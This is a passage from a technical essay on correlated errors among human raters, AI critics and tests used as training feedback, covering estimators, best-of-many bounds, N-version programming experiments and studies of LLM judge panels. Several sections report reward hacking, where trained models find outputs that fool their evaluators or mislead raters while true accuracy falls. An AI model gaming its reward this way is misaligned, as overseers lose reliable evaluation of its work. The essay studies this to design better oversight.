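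Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to correct for this. The method needs at least two judges and two anchors, and it assumes that a single shared error c runs through all of them. Let K be the covariance between two judges' scores, M1 and M2 the covariances between the judges' average and each anchor, and P the covariance between the anchors. Then

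Var(q) = (K P − M1 M2) / (K + P − M1 − M2)

and the shared error is K − Var(q). If quality has a variance of 1 in the example above, K is 1.9, M1 and M2 are both 1.45, and P is 1.225. The formula gives 0.225 / 0.225 = 1, and so recovers the shared error of 0.9. It breaks down when an anchor carries the shared error at full strength, because the denominator is then zero. A method that trusts one anchor completely fares worse. If that anchor is biased, it reports the other biased anchor as clean.

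The formula works in simulations, but both real panels Sunkavalli examined, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers, failed the paper's test of its assumptions. Even if a panel passed, a bias that affected every judge and every anchor equally could go undetected, because the formula would count it as quality.

Cases with known answers avoid most of these difficulties. Arbuzov suggests having each judge score the same case several times. The spread of a judge's scores measures its random noise, and their distance from the known answer measures its bias. Comparing these biases across judges shows how much bias they share. Comparing two panels cannot reveal shared bias, because panels with the same bias agree more.

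### Choosing the best of many outputs

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed set of outputs, but training and selection both favour outputs that the panel overrates. The simplest case is best-of-K selection, where a model writes K outputs and the system keeps the one with the highest panel score. An output can come first because it is good or because the panel overrates it, so the winner's score tends to be too high. Arbuzov compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

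Let v be the panel error, and suppose that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance. The winner's average overstatement is then at most

√(2 v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. The proof starts from the largest error among the K outputs, which is at least as large as the winner's. For any positive number λ, e raised to λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the same expression over all K errors. Under the bell-curve condition, each term in that sum averages at most e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2, and choosing λ = √(2 log K / v) makes this as small as possible. The K outputs need not be independent of each other.

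For two of the panels of five, the bound has these values, in units of one judge's standard deviation:

| Outputs compared | Shared error 0.5 | Shared error 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| 32 | 2.04 | 2.53 |
| 1,024 | 2.88 | 3.57 |

If the judges' errors follow a bell curve, the differences between judges are unrelated to their average, so the winning output shows no more disagreement than any other, however extensive the search. On average, the winner's true quality can fall short of the best available output's by as much as twice the bound.

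Arbuzov calculates how much a panel overstates the winner's log-odds of success when it ranks 20 equally good models. One judge overstates them by 2.09. Ten judges with unrelated tastes reduce the error to 0.66, but ten whose tastes have a correlation of 0.9 reduce it only to 1.07, and adding more such judges would never bring it below 0.89.

Selecting the output with the highest score can still improve quality, even if that score overstates the output's quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated selection from up to 65,536 outputs, with quality and error drawn independently. The selected output's true quality kept rising with the number of outputs when the error followed a bell curve. It never rose significantly above zero when the error came from a Lévy distribution, in which extreme values are so common that the variance is infinite.

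The bound therefore depends heavily on how often extreme errors occur. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the square root of log K with (log K)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for a bell curve and smaller when extreme errors are more common. Going from K = 32 outputs to 1,024 doubles log K, which multiplies the bound by 1.4 for a bell curve and by 4 for θ = 0.5. An exploit that earns a huge undeserved reward on rare outputs is one such extreme error, and a variance estimated from ordinary outputs may not reflect it at all.

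Tests on real reward models show the same pattern on a small scale. With two judges, the largest panel error among the candidates rose from 0.17 for 2 answers to 1.02 for 32. Adding the second judge reduced this error by 26% for 2 answers but only 13% for 32. A panel of four judges from three model families was worth about 1.5 effective judges. Compared with a single judge, this panel reduced the overstatement of the winning answer's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one answering model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The gap in quality between the winning answer and the best available one shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, respectively. These figures use another reward model as the only anchor, so its noise may account for part of the apparent shared error.

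In a further test, five judges chose among 32 attempts at each of 120 mathematics problems with known answers. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct attempt, but averaging the judges' scores yielded a correct one on only 10% of problems. Penalising answers on which the judges disagreed raised this to 10.8%, a difference well within chance, and the CARE method also did no better than the plain average. Only about 3% of the answering model's attempts were correct, so a stronger model might give a different result. In a small training trial, choosing the prompts with the most disagreement also had no reliable benefit over choosing at random, but the trial had only three pairs of runs and could have missed a real benefit.

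In reinforcement learning, the search continues for thousands of steps, and the model learns from what it finds. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics without an answer key. The reward was based on the average confidence of four language models, including the one being trained, that the answer was correct. Accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model had found stock patterns of reasoning that most of the four models rated highly even when the answer was wrong.

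Training with a single evaluator collapsed in the same way. In that setting, Rentschler and Roberts also tried anchoring the evaluator by showing it the correct answer on a small fraction of the prompts. With 10% of the prompts anchored, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run, and with 1% it fell only slightly.

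## Why different sources make the same mistakes

A correlation of 0.3 between the errors of two sources can make false agreement five times as common, as the example with error rates of 10% and 5% showed. Sources can reach such a correlation without influencing each other, because some outputs are harder to judge than others. Software engineers worked this out in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions on every input, and the majority decides the result. Like comparing feedback sources, this method relies on the hope that people who work separately will make different mistakes.

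### Hard items

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who might write the program. For each input x, let the difficulty θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on it. A program picked at random then fails with probability p, the average of θ(x) over all inputs. Two programs picked at random both fail on a given input with probability θ(x)², since nothing links the two programmers. Averaging over the inputs gives

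P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = p² + Var(θ)

The second step is the definition of variance. A variance is never negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally hard. If difficulty varies, two independently written programs will on average fail together with probability greater than p².

The same reasoning applies to feedback sources, with wrong outputs in place of inputs and wrongful approvals in place of failures. Suppose 20% of the wrong outputs each fool half of all sources and the rest fool none. The average error rate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Two sources both err on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of the wrong outputs, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The extra 4 percentage points are the variance of difficulty and correspond to a correlation of 0.44. Errors are still independent within the hard 20%, and the correlation appears only when hard and easy outputs are pooled.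 Holding the correct verdict fixed is therefore not enough to make errors independent.

Majority voting doesn't reduce the error rate in this example. Each source is wrong half the time on the hard outputs, so a majority of three sources, or of 101, is also wrong half the time, and the panel's error rate stays at 10%. Requiring unanimous approval works much better. Three sources all approve only 2.5% of the wrong outputs and five approve 0.6%, though the trainer will also face more objections to correct outputs. If 60% of sources misjudged each hard output, instead of half, every extra pair of voters would make the panel worse. Eckhardt and Lee also worked through this possibility. In a milder example of theirs, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote then needs 17 versions to get below one failure in a billion.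 It would need only 5 if failures were independent.

The formula assumes that both sources come from the same population. If they are of different kinds, A and B, each kind has its own difficulty for every item, and the result becomes

P(both err) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance between two sources' errors can be zero or negative. If test suites pass one fifth of the wrong outputs and critics pass a different fifth, no wrong output passes both. A trainer should therefore choose kinds of sources that tend to make mistakes on different outputs, which is a stronger condition than keeping the sources separate.

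### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed faults that the versions shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

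Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and eight versions failed together on each of two inputs. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, students from both universities had made each of the shared faults.

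Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the method's inventors, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked too casually, that the testing was thin and that the problem was too small to allow diverse designs. They added that identical faults had been rare in their own experiment. Knight and Leveson quoted these objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* and answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

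Knight and Leveson had the better case on the statistical question. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics ran the same kind of analysis on 20 other programs in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and, by Knight and Leveson's account, also rejected independence. Butler and Finelli likewise concluded, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that nobody could justify treating independence as an axiom. The objection about the programs' size is stronger, since the longest of the 27 had about a thousand lines and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they used.

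Redundancy still helped considerably. Voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, although the published failure rates imply that it would have fallen to about 0.000001 if the versions had failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several vendors. They collected 48 programs in Python, Rust and Pascal that passed 200 tests, and ran them on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did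 little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which a correlation could exist, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting among three programs helped here too, reducing the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst trio. Voting removed the errors that only one bad program made, but left a mistake that many programs shared.

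### Common origin

An item's difficulty measures how many sources get it wrong, but doesn't explain why they do. With AI critics, one likely reason is that they learned from similar material by similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a résumé-screening task. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models and mostly more options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

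When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. Accuracy had a much larger effect than developer on the smaller leaderboard, where Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree about 13 points more often when both are wrong than two average models do. So a trainer who replaces a critic with a more accurate one from a rival company may still end up with a pair whose errors are more alike.

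A source that only approves or rejects can be wrong about a bad output in just one way, by approving it. Two such sources always agree when both err, so the measure that matters is how often both err. Agreement on a particular wrong answer matters when a critic solves the problem itself and approves any answer that matches its own. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers to grade the others. Each model used as the grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer.

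In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that similarity between models rose with capability. Their measure of similarity equals zero when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty alone does not seem to explain the trend.

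Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the free-form answers of 39 others without an answer key, and the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between score and similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the answering model's accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from a small model of its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

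Both studies used models that are now old, but the pattern has persisted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, well above the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier work on other questions.

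Mixing models helps to some extent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

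The fact that two models come from different companies is still weak evidence that they fail differently. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed false agreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a more direct guide, the structure that two models' answers share. It measures this by how much better a compression program does on the answers together than separately, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Pairs whose answers shared less structure also shared fewer wrong answers on unrelated tests, though the correlation was only about −0.2. Panels of five models chosen for low shared structure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels.

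### Common information

Sources whose training has nothing in common can still make the same mistakes if they look at the same evidence. Suppose the checkout patch works only if the shop's database stores discount codes in capital letters. A human reviewer and an AI critic who see only the patch's text can't tell whether the database does this. If they would approve the patch when it works, they would also approve it when it fails, because the text is the same in both cases. A more capable critic would not help unless it asked about the database. A test that runs the patch on the real database would show whether it works.

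In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, such a patch may have a difficulty close to 1 for sources that only read it and close to 0 for sources that run it. Missing evidence is therefore a worse problem than ordinary difficulty, where each extra source has some chance of noticing the error.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes close to showing the effect in AI judges. It compared how ordinary language models and another kind of judge, called a decision model, grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to high effort. The human graders may have followed conventions missing from the criteria, which no judge could have known. Alternatively, every judge may have read the criteria too literally or learned similar habits in training. The data cannot separate these explanations.

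People and AI critics can also respond to the same misleading features of a text. Goel and colleagues note that AI judges have known biases, such as favouring long answers, and that human raters share some of these biases. A human and an AI critic may therefore approve a long, confident but wrong explanation for the same reason.

Sources can also make the same mistake because they share an ambiguous request. If a customer asks for a discount "on each order" and means each item, the model that writes the patch and the person who writes the tests may both assume one discount per order. Putting the request into different forms helps a little. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into precise specifications, either twice in one formal language or once in each of two deliberately different ones. On one benchmark, two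 wrong specifications had the same meaning in 10.1% of same-language pairs and 5.7% of different-language pairs. On a second benchmark, the rate fell only from 25.2% to 21.9%. Both translations still started from the same English text, so using a second formal language could not supply information missing from that text.

### Contamination

A trainer can also create shared error by letting one source influence another. Suppose a human rater and a critic would each approve 20% of wrong patches, independently of each other. Now let the rater see the critic's verdict first and simply copy it half the time. The rater still approves 20% of the wrong patches overall, but the share that both approve becomes

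0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%

These figures match those of the correlated pair in the earlier table of 100 wrong patches, where the correlation is 0.5. Checking only the rater's accuracy would not reveal the effect, because that accuracy has not changed. Hiding the critic's verdict until the rater has recorded their own would remove the effect. A trainer who wants the critic to help the rater can still collect a second human verdict after showing the critic's, as long as only the first counts as an independent source.

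The problem is more serious when a model writes the tests that grade it. If the model misunderstands how two discount codes combine, it may write the misunderstanding into both the patch and the expected totals, and the patch will pass. Human programmers have a similar problem. In their reply, Knight and Leveson suggest that people who construct test data are likely to make the same errors as those who write the programs. They cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. Having somebody else write the tests from the original request, without seeing the patch, removes the direct influence, but the new test writer could still make the same error independently.

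Shared errors can also go unnoticed when agreement between sources is used to decide what is correct. Knight and Leveson describe two earlier experiments that treated an output as correct whenever two versions of a program agreed on it. These experiments could have missed mistakes that the versions shared, and could easily have overestimated how reliable the versions were.

### Optimisation

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the inputs come from a fixed distribution, but training changes the mix of outputs that the sources have to judge. In the earlier example, a fifth of the wrong outputs fool half of all sources. If training raised that share to three fifths, the average error rate would rise from 10% to 30% and the rate of joint errors from 5% to 15%, even though no source had become worse.

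Using several sources for the reward slows a model's learning to exploit their errors, but it also selects for whatever all of them miss. Suppose the reward requires approval from both the tests and a critic, and that each initially approves 20% of wrong patches, independently of the other. Both then approve 4% of wrong patches, and training discourages the other 96%. If training succeeds completely, every wrong patch the model still writes is one that both sources approve, so false agreement has risen from 4% of wrong patches to 100%. There may be far fewer wrong patches by then, or there may be more if those that both sources approve are easier for the model to write than correct ones. In either case, the sources no longer disagree about the model's wrong patches, and a low correlation measured before training no longer describes them.

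Ordinary debugging has a mild version of this effect. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and one of their explanations was that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models how debugging makes each version more reliable but can make the versions less diverse. In the UCLA experiment, 2 of the 82 faults removed before acceptance formed an identical pair, compared with 2 of the 11 found later. The larger share among the later faults is consistent with this effect, but the numbers are too small to prove much.

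Training searches for errors much more thoroughly than a programmer with a debugger does. The model that Rentschler and Roberts trained found errors that most of its four evaluators missed, and models trained on human approval can likewise learn to mislead their raters. The usual precaution is to keep at least one source out of the reward, so that the model isn't directly trained to satisfy it. That source must also fail for different reasons from the rewarded ones, because a held-out critic with the same blind spot will approve the same exploit. A developer who trains many models and keeps the one that scores best with the held-out source is also optimising against that source.

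### Choosing pairs

The five causes affect each pair of sources differently. Few experiments have measured these pairs directly, so the entries below are inferences from the evidence on those causes.

| Pair | Likely shared blind spot | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater and AI critic | Errors that do not show in the text, and wrong answers that are long, fluent or confident | Let one of them run the code or look up the facts, and record the human verdict before showing the critic's |
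| Tests and AI critic | A requirement that the test writer and the critic misread in the same way, especially if the same model does both jobs | Have a person or a dissimilar model write the tests from the original request, without seeing the patch |
| Tests and outcome data | Rare inputs that neither the tests nor the first users reach, and damage that users do not notice, such as a security hole | Generate unusual inputs, observe for longer, and audit code that has drawn no complaints |
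| Human rater and outcome data | A false impression of success, when the person who approved the work also decides whether to keep it | Record facts that do not depend on that person's opinion, such as whether later customers paid the right total |
| AI critic and AI critic | Misconceptions from similar training, and anything missing from the text that both read | Choose critics by their shared errors on outputs with known answers, and give one of them different evidence |

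## Measuring how independent the sources are

A trainer who pairs two sources because they should fail for different reasons still has to check that they do. The most reliable check takes a sample of outputs whose verdicts are known from audits or reference solutions and tests whether both sources misjudge the same ones. Methods that don't need known verdicts take less work, but they either assume the sources are independent or detect only part of their shared error.

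### The effective number of judges

Run every source on the sample, and write a 1 for each output it misjudges and a 0 for each output it judges correctly. The resulting list is the source's error vector. The correlation between two error vectors shows how far the errors overlap. The average correlation over all pairs, r, gives the effective number of judges in a panel of k:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

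Suppose each source's error has variance V and any two errors have correlation r. The average of k such errors has variance V(1 + (k − 1)r) / k, and the average of n unrelated errors has variance V / n. Setting the two equal gives the formula. If the k errors are unrelated, n equals k, and if they are identical, n is 1. Adding judges never raises n above 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is worth at most two judges with unrelated errors.

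Correlation between the sources' errors needs to be calculated separately for wrong outputs and correct outputs. In the earlier table with independent errors, adding 100 correct patches that neither source misjudges raises the correlation between the error vectors from 0 to 0.11, only because all the errors now fall in one half of the sample. The wrong outputs matter more for training, since an error there means that a source approved a wrong output. *JuryProbe* (2026) concentrates on this kind of error in factual claims, where judges miss the same corrupted claim.

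Some correlation will appear by chance, and some because many sources misjudge the same hard outputs. A permutation test can check for correlation beyond these two causes. The trainer groups the outputs by difficulty and, within each group, shuffles each source's error vector separately. Each source keeps the same number of errors in each group, but the errors fall on random outputs. Recomputing r after each of several thousand shuffles gives the range expected if the sources had nothing in common except difficulty. An actual r above that range suggests another link between them. A trainer should worry about the correlation even if difficulty explains it, because both sources still miss the same wrong outputs.

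### What nine AI judges were worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about two effective votes. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair. Kohli treated their majority label as the correct answer and used the amount of disagreement among them to measure difficulty.

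The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Correlations between pairs ranged from 0.16 (Gemini and Llama 4 Scout) to 0.60 (Gemini and Claude). Shuffling the errors 10,000 times within three levels of difficulty gave an average correlation of 0.06, and no shuffle came near 0.391. However, difficulty was measured by human disagreement, which is an imperfect guide to which items are hard for models, so difficulty may account for more of the correlation than this test suggests.

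A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. To estimate how well independent judges would do, Kohli simulated each judge's answers separately, using that judge's record on pairs with the same correct label and difficulty. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). If the judges had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been wrong only about once in 5,000 cases. On another 22 pairs, every judge was wrong, but they did not all choose the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would have shown some disagreement.

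Kohli repeated the measurement on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt.

| Task | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation fits (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
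| Which answer is better (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

More complex ways of combining the votes recovered little of the shortfall. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, which requires an answer key, raised the first figure only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Across the four tasks, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual majority and the independent one. A method that also used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering lowered the effective number to 1.94, and keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93.

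Human annotators did better on the same items, with an effective number of 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Kohli estimated these figures by drawing ten of the hundred labels for each item at random, without tracking individual annotators. The comparison also favours the humans because their majority label served as the correct answer, so when most annotators made the same mistake, a model that avoided it was marked wrong.

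Three of these four tasks are language inference, and nobody was training a model against the panel. The numbers therefore come from ordinary material, not from outputs optimised to exploit what the judges miss. RewardBench, the task closest to RLHF, had the lowest effective number of the four.

Larger panels run into the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three inference datasets and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. When the target was the full spread of human answers instead of the single correct label, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels. Choosing members by their errors helped somewhat. Replacing at most two members in panels of the five or seven most accurate models raised a measure of diversity by 25% to 56% and slightly improved accuracy. The replaced models were among the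 six most accurate, and their replacements ranked fifteenth or lower.

The measured correlation between judges' errors also helps predict a panel's accuracy fairly well. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), predictions for juries drawn from a single model were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, but by less than 1 point when they allowed for the correlation.

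### What the number leaves out

The effective number of judges depends only on how their errors overlap, not on how many errors they make, so a new source can make a panel more accurate without raising that number. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven AI judges assess 3,241 programs without seeing any test results, then replaced one judge, chosen at random, with the verdict of a fifth of the tests. The effective number barely changed (−0.04, with a margin of error that includes zero), but the majority vote became 1.8 points more accurate. The whole gain came from the 16% of programs on which the judges had split four to three, where accuracy rose by 11 points, because changing one vote cannot overturn a wider majority.

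Running code didn't guarantee independent errors either. On one set of problems, the tests' errors had an average correlation of 0.31 with the judges' errors, slightly higher than the 0.28 among the judges themselves. On LiveCodeBench, a harder set, the figures were −0.04 and 0.26. The experiment favored the tests, because they were part of the full suite that defined the correct verdict and so could err only by approving a faulty program. On the first set, the tests alone were 87.6% accurate, more than any mixed panel. A trainer choosing between sources needs both the effective number and the rate of false agreement, which combines accuracy and correlation.

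Outcomes can be a poor answer key for measuring independence, even when they are known with certainty. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* took each model's predicted probability, subtracted 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and correlated these errors over 568 questions. The average correlation was 0.77, which is equivalent to about 1.2 effective judges out of three. But chance affects whether each event happens, and this adds a shared component to the models' errors that raises their correlation. If every event had a 50% chance and two forecasters missed that figure independently, typically by 10 points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.96, because the same 0 or 1 is subtracted from both forecasts. The same problem arises if a trainer treats a user's decision to keep a patch as the correct verdict, since users sometimes discard good patches.

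### Estimating accuracy from agreement

We can estimate how accurate three sources are without knowing the correct verdicts, provided that the sources err independently. Accurate sources agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do, and the agreement rates of the three pairs are enough to solve for the three accuracies. Dawid and Skene published the best-known method of this kind in 1979, and later work simplified it.

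Suppose each source is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, and call the first two accuracies a1 and a2. Two independent sources agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a1 a2 + (1 − a1)(1 − a2)

Let x = 2a − 1, so that x is 0 for a source that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. Let c12 be twice the agreement between sources 1 and 2, minus 1. Multiplying out the formula above gives c12 = x1 x2, and the other two pairs work the same way. Then

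x1² = c12 c13 / c23

because x2 and x3 cancel. With accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of outputs, sources 1 and 3 on 66%, and sources 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so x1² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. That makes x1 equal to 0.8 and recovers the accuracy of 0.9.

The calculation cannot determine the sign of x. Three sources that were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree exactly as often as three that were wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. *Embroid* (2023), which uses this method to combine weak classifiers, therefore assumes every source does better than chance. It also assumes the proportion of each label is known. Dawid and Skene's method allows a source to have different error rates on correct and wrong outputs. It starts from a guess at the correct verdicts, such as the majority vote, and estimates each source's error rates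 against that guess. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

Now suppose that sources 2 and 3 are AI critics with a common weakness. Their accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.7, but they agree on 80% of outputs instead of 62%. Both are now wrong on 15% of outputs, compared with 6% under independence, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.49. The value of c23 rises to 0.60, and x1² falls to 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.60 = 0.256. The same three formulas now give these results:

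| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Estimate when all errors are independent | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Estimate when sources 2 and 3 share errors | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The method rates the best source as the worst because it treats the critics' extra agreement as evidence of accuracy. This would cause serious errors if the trainer used the estimates to weight the votes. Both critics contradict source 1 on 20% of outputs. Source 1 is right in 67.5% of these cases, but the estimates imply that the critics are right in 98% of them.

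Even given the true accuracies, a method that treats the critics as independent would count their agreement twice. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give an example with three judges in which such a method uses the correct accuracy for every judge but assigns the wrong answer a probability close to 1. They also prove that the error can persist no matter how many judges are added. Their method, which models the links between judges, outperformed the classical ones on three real datasets.

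With only three sources, nothing in the data warns the trainer. Three agreements determine three accuracies exactly, so the wrong answer fits as well as the right one. A fourth source provides a check. If all four err independently, then

c12 c34 = c13 c24 = c14 c23

Suppose the fourth source has an accuracy of 0.75 and errs independently of the others. In the example with the linked critics, the first two products are both 0.096 but the third is 0.24, so the trainer knows that some errors are linked. But the data would look the same if sources 1 and 4 were linked instead of sources 2 and 3, and the two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about which source is best.

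*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) reviews earlier work and notes that most methods of this family rest on similar assumptions. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that nearly independent errors may come from advisers who have not communicated or from algorithms built on different principles. However, Knight and Leveson's programmers had not communicated either, and their programs still failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

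Gorbett and colleagues tested the Dawid–Skene method on language models that judged whether claims were true or false. Two models should agree on a wrong answer no more often than the lower of their estimated error rates. On a dataset of film reviews, about two thirds of the pairs exceeded this limit.

Without independence or some outside information, the verdicts cannot show how many outputs are correct. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that any share from 0% to 100% then fits the data. Their proof considers a panel that gives every pattern of votes as often on correct outputs as on wrong ones, so its votes look the same whatever the share of correct outputs. Assuming that correct outputs tend to get at least as many approvals as wrong ones does not help, because this panel satisfies that assumption too.

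Suppose a modest number of audits shows that a test suite passes at least 95% of correct patches and fails at least 80% of wrong ones. If the suite passes 80% of a new batch, then by the results of Chen and colleagues, between 75% and 84% of the patches in that batch are correct. This range holds without any assumption about independence, as long as the audited rates hold for the new batch.

### Contradictions as evidence of shared error

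The consistency floor of Gorbett and colleagues is the rate at which two sources both accept a claim and its opposite. You can measure it without an answer key and without assuming anything about the sources' independence. A trainer could apply it to two AI critics by asking each one whether a patch calculates the right total for a given order and, in a separate session, whether it calculates a wrong one. If both critics say yes to both questions, they share an error.

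The fraction of shared error that the floor caught depended on the dataset and on how the experimenters read the models' verdicts. After they corrected for the models' bias towards answering yes, the floor caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the models' answers. For one type of probe on a reading-comprehension dataset, it caught only 5%, because the probes had learned to treat opposite claims consistently. The guarantee fails if a pair is badly written, so that both claims are true or both are false.

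The same experiments show why a trainer should measure each pair of models instead of relying on who developed them. Choosing models from different families made their errors less correlated, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims with one type of probe, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models came from different families.

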